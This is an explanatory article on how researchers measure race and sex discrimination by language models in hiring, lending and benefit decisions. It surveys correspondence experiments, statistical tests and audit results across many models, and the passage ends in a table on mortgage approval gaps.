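# Discrimination and Political Bias in Language Models That Decide Who Gets Loans, Jobs, Benefits and Care

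## How is discrimination by a language model measured?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It produces a whole answer by choosing a next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model on an enormous body of text only to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is called a pre-trained model, or a "base model" in many papers. It continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the model further to do what users ask and to follow norms the developers have chosen, including norms about race and sex. Several papers call this stage "alignment".

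Bias can enter a model in pre-training, through the prejudices in text written by people, and in post-training. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that post-training curbs the openly discriminatory output of unaligned models but may introduce new biases. Some researchers therefore test models both before and after post-training, as *Monocultural Biases* (2026) does for ten models.

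A language model will answer almost any written request, so an employer, a bank or a hospital can give it a person's file and ask what to decide. An allocation decision gives or denies someone something of value, such as a loan, an interview, a benefit or treatment. Courts have begun to hear complaints about software that makes these decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

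To study such decisions, researchers need a definite answer from the model, and the simplest way to get one is to require a yes or no. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature, a parameter that controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero so that it would give its most probable answer. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a short written assessment and then a score from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). Other tests have the model choose between two candidates, which is called a pairwise choice, or rank several.

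### Why a gap in outcomes is not enough

Suppose a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants. This measured difference in outcomes between groups is called a disparity, whatever its cause. The model may have reacted to race, but the applicants may also have differed in experience, in the jobs they applied for, or in other ways that nobody recorded.

Gaebler and colleagues obtained applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They then computed the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. When only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants had the higher rate, and with a cutoff of 3 the rates were nearly equal. These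 estimates were imprecise, but even exact figures would not have shown whether the model or the pool of applicants produced the gap.

From here on, "discrimination" means a disparity caused by the group attribute itself, whether it favors or disadvantages the group. Researchers can test for it by changing only that attribute and checking whether the decision changes.

### The correspondence experiment

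Economists developed ways to measure discrimination long before language models existed. In early audit studies, pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, applied in person for the same jobs or flats. Critics doubted that any two people could match in every respect an employer might notice, and the actors knew what the study was about, which could affect how they behaved. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead of actors.

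They started with real résumés from job-search websites, replaced the schools and employers with ones from another city so that no real job seeker could be recognised, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones. To choose names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then showed résumés to people in public places in Chicago and asked what race they thought the applicant was. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not think of them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

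The economists ran a correspondence experiment, a test that sends a decision-maker applications identical except for a signal of group membership and compares the decisions. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two strong and two weak, and randomly chose which strong one and which weak one carried a Black-sounding name. Employers' calls went to voice mailboxes. Because the names were assigned at random, résumés with Black and White names were alike on average in everything else, including things the researchers never thought to measure. A difference in callbacks could therefore be attributed to the names.

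Language models suit this design better than employers do. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so studies of employers have to compare averages over different résumés. A model retains nothing between separate requests, so a researcher can submit the same résumé twice under different names and compare the two answers directly. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real teaching application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They replaced names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and blanked out other clues, such as a mention of a husband.

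Many commercial models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who built the test suite *AgentFairBench*, sent identical requests repeatedly to three hosted models and got the same score back only 35% to 56% of the time. A difference between the scores for "Emily" and "Lakisha" may therefore be no more than the difference between two runs for "Emily", so researchers need to measure the variation between runs before they interpret a gap.

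Even a comparison with noise can mislead. One such comparison uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups. Morla and colleagues proved that if the noise is normally distributed and the names have no effect, this gap averages about 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs, because six random draws spread wider than two. An earlier draft of their paper had found a ratio of about 2.4 and reported a substantial disparity.

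In side-by-side tests, the order of the candidates can also affect the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rank four applicants at a time. The models always declared a tie when the applications were identical except for the names, and also when only a hobby differed, so these comparisons carried no information about race. The researchers then mixed stronger and weaker applications, balancing them so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 rank positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race they found on the same outcome, although the data could not establish that the position effect was larger. In a pairwise test that always lists the White candidate first, a preference for whoever comes first could therefore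 look like a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran also warn that clearing a model under one question format does not clear it under others.

### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal states the attribute, such as "the applicant is a 30-year-old Black woman". An implicit signal suggests it through a name, a college or a dialect. Explicit signals make it clear what changed, but they are unlike most real paperwork and can trigger safeguards that developers have trained into the model. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) found that GPT-4 often refused to answer when they specified a person's race. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models show less net bias when a name implies the group than when the request states it.

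*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of ways to signal a user's race. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled race by an explicit label, a first name, African American dialect, or a record of earlier conversations. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave opposite results about which race fared better, by more than sampling error. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals about a third of the time. The models were answering users' questions, not making allocation decisions, but the same problem applies to audits of those decisions.

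Part of the explanation is that a model may not detect the signal. After an explicit label, two of the three models identified Black users as Black in over 99% of cases. After a first name, GPT-5.2 did so in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list the names came from, and the smaller Llama-3.1 8B in 5% to 11%. A test based on first names could therefore find "no bias" either because the model treats groups equally or because it did not infer the user's race. Gaebler and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their altered applications and found that the race and sex the models inferred matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. Their files had full names, titles and pronouns, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A model's answers can also change with a signal even when the model does not identify the user's race from it. OLMo-2, one of the models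 in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, never labelled a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than any other model's.

Names suggest social class, and how familiar or foreign somebody is, as well as race. To check whether class mattered, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates to look up the average education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relation between that and the callbacks the name received. The question looks less settled for language models. Morla and colleagues found that the perceived social standing of their names tracked perceived race, and they treat any disparity in their data as a response to all of these associations together. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise argues that a name rarely signals only one attribute. A name experiment can show that the name changed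 the decision, but working out how much of that effect is due to race takes a further inference. Experiments that label race explicitly do not require that inference.

### The callback gap and the discrimination score

For yes-or-no decisions the usual measure is the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applicants advanced to interview, in percentage points. Take an invented example with 1,000 pairs of applications, identical within each pair except for the name:

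| | Black candidate advances | Black candidate does not |
|---|---|---|
| **White candidate advances** | 300 | 60 |
| **White candidate does not** | 35 | 605 |

The model advances 360 White candidates (36.0%) and 335 Black candidates (33.5%), a gap of 2.5 percentage points in favour of White candidates. In 905 pairs, both candidates get the same decision, so the gap comes entirely from the other 95. The model advances only the White candidate in 60 of these and only the Black candidate in 35.

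McNemar's test asks whether a split that lopsided could be luck. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about half of the 95 would fall each way. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the statistic, in the form Gao and colleagues use, is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here that gives (25 − 1)² / 95, or about 6.1. (Subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that counts move in whole steps while the reference curve is smooth.) Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and values of 6.1 or more about 1.4% of the time. That result would be significant if only one model were tested. When fourteen are tested, at least one gap of this size is fairly likely to occur by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 divided by 14, or 0.36%, and the example would not meet it.

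The test also assumes that pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues sent four pairs to each job posting, so they recomputed their margins of error by resampling whole postings 2,000 times. If a model advances nearly everyone, a name can change the outcome for only a few applicants, and a gap may not show up. Morla and colleagues therefore wrote 20 of their 48 profiles as borderline cases, along with 17 that a competent judge should clearly accept and 11 that one should clearly reject.

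The discrimination score is based on the probability a model assigns to the word "yes", which shows how close a decision was in a way the answer alone does not. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the score in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a test of the model Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision. They convert the probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and estimate how much an attribute changes the log-odds relative to a baseline person, a 60-year-old White man. A score of zero means the attribute has no effect, and a positive score means it makes a "yes" more likely. They fitted a regression that lets the effect vary from one decision to another, and report that simply averaging the differences gives nearly the same answer.

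A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by *e*, about 2.72. How much this changes the probability depends on the baseline person's chance of a "yes". If that chance is 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to about 2.72:1, and the chance rises 23 percentage points, to 73%. If it is 90%, the odds go from 9:1 to about 24.5:1, and the chance rises only about 6 points, to 96%.

Scores and callback gaps therefore do not convert into each other at a fixed rate. A model that always prints its more likely answer will print "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 90% or 96%, so the callback gap can be zero even when the score is +1.0. A shift from 49% to 51% is a score of only 0.08, but it changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Differences in ratings also have to be converted into differences in decisions. In the *Supplemental Material* to the 2025 version of their article, Gaebler and colleagues converted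 differences in average rating into differences in hiring rates. These came to a few percentage points and were largest when the employer hired only candidates with the top rating.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Each measure of discrimination tests a particular idea of fairness. Individual fairness requires that two people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision get the same decision, whatever their group. Group fairness requires that groups receive the benefit at the same or similar rates. The adverse impact ratio measures group fairness, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign.

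A lender can treat individuals equally and still produce unequal outcomes between groups. For example, a bank might lend to everyone above a certain income. If two groups send 100 applicants each, 60 from one group and 40 from the other might qualify. Changing an applicant's group would not change the decision, so the bank treats individuals equally. But the ratio of the two approval rates is 40 to 60, or 67%, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 80%. The bank could lower the income threshold for the poorer group until 60 of its members qualify. Outcomes would then be equal, but two people with the same income could get different decisions because of their group.

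American law has a rough counterpart to each idea. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a rule that ignores the characteristic but burdens one group more without sound justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees and the company could not show that a diploma mattered to the job. Salinas and colleagues place name-based tests under disparate impact because the tests vary names, which correlate with race, rather than race itself, though they acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree.

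### What the experiments cannot show

A correspondence experiment does not measure whether a model's decisions are good. Morla and colleagues never established a correct answer for their profiles and did not need one, because they measured only whether the same profile received different decisions under different names. A model that rejects every applicant has a callback gap of zero, and so does one that picks at random, apart from noise.

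The results also do not translate directly into effects on real applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted calls for an interview, so they could not tell who would have been hired or at what wage. Experiments on models are even further removed from real outcomes. Researchers often write the profiles themselves, choosing them to be informative rather than to resemble the people who actually apply, and a bank or employer may use a different prompt or model, or have staff who overrule the model. A gap of 2.5 points in an experiment could be larger or smaller in real use, depending on how many of the actual applicants are borderline cases.

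The method also cannot detect bias in the criteria, because both versions of an application contain the same facts. A model that required a diploma, as Duke Power did, would reject both the Black and the White version of an application without one, and so pass the test. Removing names does not solve this problem either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious markers from the Texas applications, the adverse impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex from what was left. A model could penalise applicants for those remaining clues and still give the same answer when only the name changed.

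## Which job applicants do models favour?

Recent tests of chat models mostly find a small advantage for women and, less consistently, for Black applicants. Some earlier studies found an advantage for White applicants, and some found one for men. The results may differ because the models have changed or because the tests differ. The largest audit is the best source for checking whether models have changed over time, because it gave fourteen models the same task.

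### Fourteen models on one task

Gao and colleagues chose about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States to match the large employers in a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters. For each advertisement they wrote four pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. For the sex comparison they paired men with women of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs.

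The table below shows gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model advanced more White candidates, or more men. "n.s." marks a gap that is not significant after correcting for the number of models.

| Model | Share advanced in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 n.s. | +0.11 n.s. |
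| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 n.s. | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 n.s. | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 n.s. | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 n.s. | −0.03 n.s. |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 n.s. | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 n.s. |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
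| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, is the oldest model in the table and the only one that favoured White candidates or men. Seven of the thirteen later models favoured Black candidates by a margin that was still statistically significant after the correction, and nine of the twelve with results for sex favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap of all, advancing roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex.

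Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among real employers. This comparison is misleading, because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nine candidates in ten, while employers call back very few. In log-odds, which account for this difference, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about 0.26. That is twice the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's gap in points was bigger. But it is smaller than the gap of about 0.4 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where applicants with Black names were called back about 6.5% of the time and those with White names 50% more often.

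### Did the bias reverse after 2023?

Gao and colleagues explain these results as a sequence in which the earliest models reproduced the pro-White patterns in their training text, post-training then made models favour minority candidates, and better post-training is now moving them towards neutrality. Their audit did not compare any model before and after post-training, so it could not test this explanation. The data also fit the sequence less well than the summary suggests.

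Pro-White bias was not general among the models of 2023, and the evidence for a pro-White stage comes from one model. Gaebler and colleagues altered the names and other details in real applications for teaching posts, then tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, including Claude 2 and others from 2023. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured Black applicants in experiments by Tamkin and colleagues.

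Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. The model version they tested dates from January 2024, so OpenAI may have reversed the bias in an update, or the two tasks may have produced opposite results with much the same model. The preference for women and minorities persisted each time they changed details of their task. They reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back. They removed the interview transcripts, so that the model saw only résumés. They also replaced the name of the Texas district with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, because they suspected that GPT-3.5 might be responding to the Texas district's diversity. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues describe the preference as slight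 and hypothesise that post-training caused it.

The return to neutrality is also hard to find outside OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is the newest model in the panel (April 2026) and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. Model size may matter as much as date. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B only four months apart, but Gao and colleagues found a gap of 3.01 points in the smaller model and no detectable gap in the larger one.

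They also report that models which favour Black candidates tend to favour women, and they take this as a hint of a common cause. This pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the two columns of the table is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no relationship among the later models.

Gao and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers, so an employer who left it on might see a different result. Names may also have affected individual decisions even though the model's average gap was zero. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4% of the total), favouring the White candidate in 871 and the Black candidate in 904. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs, but its gap is significant because it favoured the Black candidate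 in 354 of them. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which Gao and colleagues do not report measuring. They also do not explain why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the prompt was the same.

A model can also appear neutral because it barely distinguishes between candidates. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several with little apparent bias could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Gao and colleagues do not report whether their models advanced stronger candidates more often than weaker ones, so the models that showed no gap may have appeared neutral for this reason.

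### Choosing between a man and a woman

The advantage for women is larger when a model has to pick one of two candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Language models wrote the CVs and job descriptions, which covered 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so men and women had the same CVs and were listed first equally often.

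The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. All 22 models favoured women, and women were chosen more often in every profession, although the margin for carpenters was not significant. The preference tended to be stronger in professions where more American workers are women. Stating each candidate's sex explicitly raised the women's share to 58.9%. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, so the names had caused it.

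Rozado then asked the models to rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, a negligible amount, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Choosing between two CVs probably magnifies a small preference because the CVs are nearly equal in merit. A model that rates both an 8 has shown no bias, but if it must choose one, even a slight preference for a woman's name can decide the choice. Employers face a similar situation when they choose among a few closely matched finalists, but are less likely to when they sort a large and uneven pile of applications.

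The models in Rozado's panel that reason at length before they answer, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still showed the preference and did not differ consistently from the rest. This bears only indirectly on the worry about GPT-5.4-mini, because the models, the task and the attribute that changes the decision may all interact.

Order affected the choice more than sex did. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one of the 22 significantly preferred the first candidate, and the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to choose the second. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, found a much stronger order effect in GPT-4o-mini. When a man and a woman competed, the model chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, and it chose the woman 54.8% of the time. If each sex occupied the favoured position equally often, these figures imply that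 a woman in that position won about 98% of the time and a man about 88%. The woman's overall share was close to even mainly because position determined most of the choices.

### Black men and Black women

An audit that examines race and sex separately can miss how a model treats a particular combination of the two, such as Black men. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions. They had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

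The effect of race depended on sex. Black women scored 0.16 points above White women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below White men. Because these differences partly cancel, the average over both sexes was only −0.07 points, which is not significant at the usual 5% level and hides the effect of race within each sex.

These differences are tiny on a scale of 100, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small change in the average can mean that some candidates' scores moved by five points. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher, White women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. The advantage for women was larger for applicants from California and New York, and the penalty for Black men was larger for those from Florida,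 Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues treat the variation by state as only suggestive, because the study covered just five states and the prompt contained nothing about politics.

The team later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and published the results in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models favoured women, but they attribute the penalty for Black men to "most" of the models in one place and to all five in another.

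Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, with men and women combined. A penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women could cancel out in that figure, as they nearly did in the GPT-3.5 scores. Gao and colleagues wrote profiles for all four combinations of race and sex, so they had the data to check, but their published tables do not show the racial gap for men and women separately. Some of the models with no overall racial gap may therefore still treat Black men worse than White men.

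### Studies that found White applicants ahead

The strongest evidence of a pro-White preference comes from a different kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three text-embedding models. An embedding model does not write an answer. It turns a document into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and developers train it so that related documents receive vectors that point in similar directions. To screen applicants, the researchers computed the vector **j** of a job description and the vector **r** of each résumé, and measured how closely the two aligned with the cosine similarity:

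cos(**j**, **r**) = (**j** · **r**) / (|**j**| |**r**|)

The researchers put names associated with Black and White men and women at the top of more than 500 real résumés. They then ranked the résumés against real job descriptions in nine occupations, and tested whether each group had its fair share of the top places. The ranking used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors representing a résumé and a job description point the same way. Résumés from the right occupation scored on average 0.044 higher than the others, so the measure does capture some relevance.

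White names had significantly more of the top places than Black names in 85.1% of the tests, while Black names had significantly more in 8.6%. Women's names did better than men's in only 11.1% of the tests that compared the sexes. Black men's names did worst, losing to those of other groups in up to 100% of comparisons.

The 85.1% figure measures how often a gap was statistically significant, and with thousands of résumés even a small gap can be significant. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data to measure how large the gaps were. For one of the three models, they computed the adverse impact ratio between White and Black men among the 50 highest-ranked résumés in each screening. The ratio averaged 0.76. It fell below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 in 55% of the screenings and below two-thirds in 21%.

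Even these figures probably overstate the bias. This version of the ratio always divides the smaller rate by the larger, so chance alone will push it below 1. If a coin toss decided which of two equal-sized groups received each of the 50 places, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The comparison is rough, because copies of the same résumé under different names tend to rank close together, which should make a fair model's selections more even than coin tosses. Still, 55% is much less alarming when compared with 48% rather than zero. The ratio also does not show which group was selected more often, so evidence for the direction of the bias has to come from the original tests.

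An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five chat models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application, without telling the models what the outcome was. The prompt gave only a first name, usually a job title, and in some versions one sentence on how qualified the person was. A simple classifier then sorted more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections. The groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

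The researchers report that the models preferred White to Hispanic applicants, accepting White men most often and Hispanic men least often. Their table for all five models only partly supports this. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three models, but a group of women had the highest rate in all five, and in three of those it was Black women. Averaged over both sexes, White applicants were ahead of Hispanic applicants in only two models, and by more than one point only in Llama 2 13B. Women were ahead of men on average in all five, though by as little as 0.1 points.

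*Fragile preferences* cites earlier studies of algorithmic hiring that found a systematic preference for male candidates, and others that found little bias or a preference for women.

### How one model can produce opposite results

Four of these audits included GPT-3.5, which gives a rough idea of how much the test itself matters.

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no on one profile | White candidates ahead | Men ahead |
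| Gaebler and colleagues | Written summary, then a score from 1 to 5 on a real teaching application | Minority candidates ahead | Women ahead |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 on one invented résumé | Black women ahead of White women, Black men behind White men | Women ahead |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Email announcing a decision, with no résumé | White, Black and Hispanic averages within 0.6 points | Women ahead by 2.3 points |

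OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so differences between versions may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive bias by race and sex while the other found none. The table also weakens the case for a reversal after 2023, at least for sex, because the audit by Gao and colleagues is the only one in which GPT-3.5 favoured men.

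Changing one detail within a study sometimes reversed the result. In Wilson and Caliskan's experiment, that detail was how common the names were. In one set, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the names of Black men, roughly in proportion to the American population. When the researchers matched names for frequency in a different way, the group favoured in most tests could change from White to Black. Some of the preference for White names in embedding models may therefore be a preference for names that appeared more often in the model's training data. The two are hard to separate in practice because Black applicants do tend to have rarer names.

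In the email experiment, the gap between men and women could depend on how qualified the prompt said the applicant was. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, Mistral 7B accepted White women and White men at nearly the same rate, 77.3% and 76.5%. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the rates were 42.9% and 52.8%, about ten points higher for men. A test that uses only excellent résumés, or only mediocre ones, could miss a difference like this.

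Which group a model favours can also depend on the decision it is asked to make. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real résumés to seven models from 2023 and 2024, and asked in separate requests whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. Overall, women were 14.5% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The pay gap, which an audit of hiring alone would have missed, was less than three cents on the dollar across all industries.

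Model type probably explains much of the difference between Wilson and Caliskan's results and those of the other studies. Their embedding models were further trained to match documents and were not instructed to judge applicants fairly. The chat models had gone through post-training, which often includes norms about race and sex. But the studies also differ in names, résumés and how they count a preference, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of model type. A retrieval system may still determine which applications a recruiter or chat model sees, so its bias matters even if chat models do not share it.

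The most consistent finding among chat models is that they favour women. This holds whether an applicant's sex is stated or only suggested by a name, in yes-or-no decisions, ratings and pairwise choices, and in models from at least eight developers. The clearest exception is GPT-3.5-turbo in the audit by Gao and colleagues, and Webster found mixed patterns that varied with the job. The size of the advantage varies much more. In yes-or-no decisions, it ranges from nothing measurable to nearly six percentage points. When Rozado had models choose between a woman and a man, the gap reached about fourteen points.

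The results for race are less consistent. Most of the newer chat models that Gao and colleagues tested favour Black applicants slightly or show no gap. But Black men scored lower than White men in the study by An, Huang and colleagues, and did worst of all in Wilson and Caliskan's rankings. There is much less evidence on Hispanic applicants, and it conflicts. Gaebler and colleagues found that models generally rated them above White applicants with the same file, but in the email experiment most models accepted Hispanic men least often.

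## Do models treat people equally when they decide on loans, housing and benefits?

Tests of models outside hiring have found racial bias in both directions. The broadest early test, from December 2023, found that a model was more likely to decide in favor of Black applicants than White ones in almost every kind of decision. A 2024 study using real mortgage applications found that models quoted Black applicants higher interest rates and usually approved fewer of them.

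### Seventy kinds of decision

Tamkin and colleagues wanted to test a model for discrimination in uses that did not yet exist, so they had a language model invent the decisions. It listed 96 topics and wrote a template for each. Each template described a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, and ended in a yes-or-no question where "yes" had to be the good outcome for that person. The researchers threw out 26 templates, some because they mentioned children and would not make sense with an age of 90 filled in. The remaining 70 cover mortgages, public housing, welfare benefits, tourist visas and parole, as well as lighter matters such as accepting a catering order or going on a date.

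The researchers filled the blanks with nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial groups. This gave 135 people for each question and 9,450 prompts in all. A second set stated the person's age but replaced race and gender with a name. The researchers ran every prompt through Claude 2.0 and recorded the probability of a "yes" answer.

That probability varies widely between questions for reasons unrelated to who is asking. The mixed-effects regression behind the discrimination scores therefore gives each question its own baseline and lets the effect of each attribute vary between questions. The separate baselines prevent distorted estimates when a model grants nearly every refund but hardly any parole, and the varying effects let the researchers see whether an effect comes from a handful of questions.

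When the prompt stated a person's race, gender and age, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-White people over the baseline 60-year-old White man, and disfavoured people over 60. The pattern was similar across questions. The model almost always favoured Black people, and almost always disfavoured older people or treated them neutrally. When the prompt used names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them, the advantages by race and gender shrank, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

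Tamkin and colleagues also had a model rewrite the questions in six styles, including a formal bulleted list, an emotional plea and a sloppy version full of typos. Emotional wording made the effects larger and the bulleted list made them smaller, but their direction stayed the same. Adding statements to the prompt, for example that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

Age changed the model's answers, but some of those changes may have been reasonable. Age is relevant to a few of these decisions, such as whether to let someone enlist, and the test included applicants aged 100.

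The test also covered so many kinds of decisions that it had few questions about each. Nine of the 70 questions concern loans, mortgages or credit, while only one concerns welfare benefits and one concerns public housing. All the evidence comes from a single model, which Anthropic has long since replaced. Anthropic did not permit its use for high-risk automated decisions like these.

### Real mortgage applications

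In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025, first circulated in 2024) examined one kind of decision, home lending, in much more depth. They drew 1,000 applications for ordinary 30-year home loans from the records that American lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application three different scores in turn: 640 (fair), 715 (good) and 790 (very good). They labelled the applicant Black or White at each score, which made six versions of every application and 6,000 requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

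Each request listed the applicant's income, debts relative to income, credit score and race, along with the state, loan amount and property value. The model then had to say whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White ones, and the interest rates it recommended for them were 0.35 percentage points higher. A White applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to lower the chance of approval by the same amount, and by about 30 points to raise the interest rate by the same amount.

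The gaps were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, Black applicants were 13.3 percentage points less likely to get approval, and their rates were 47 basis points higher. On a loan of $334,000, the average in the national records, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

The size of the gap also depended on how the application signalled race:

| What GPT-4 Turbo saw | Approval gap, in percentage points | Interest-rate gap, in basis points |
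|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 35 |
| A distinctively Black or White name | 1.3 | 10 |
| The city in the state with the largest or smallest Black share of residents | 0.3, not significant | 6 |
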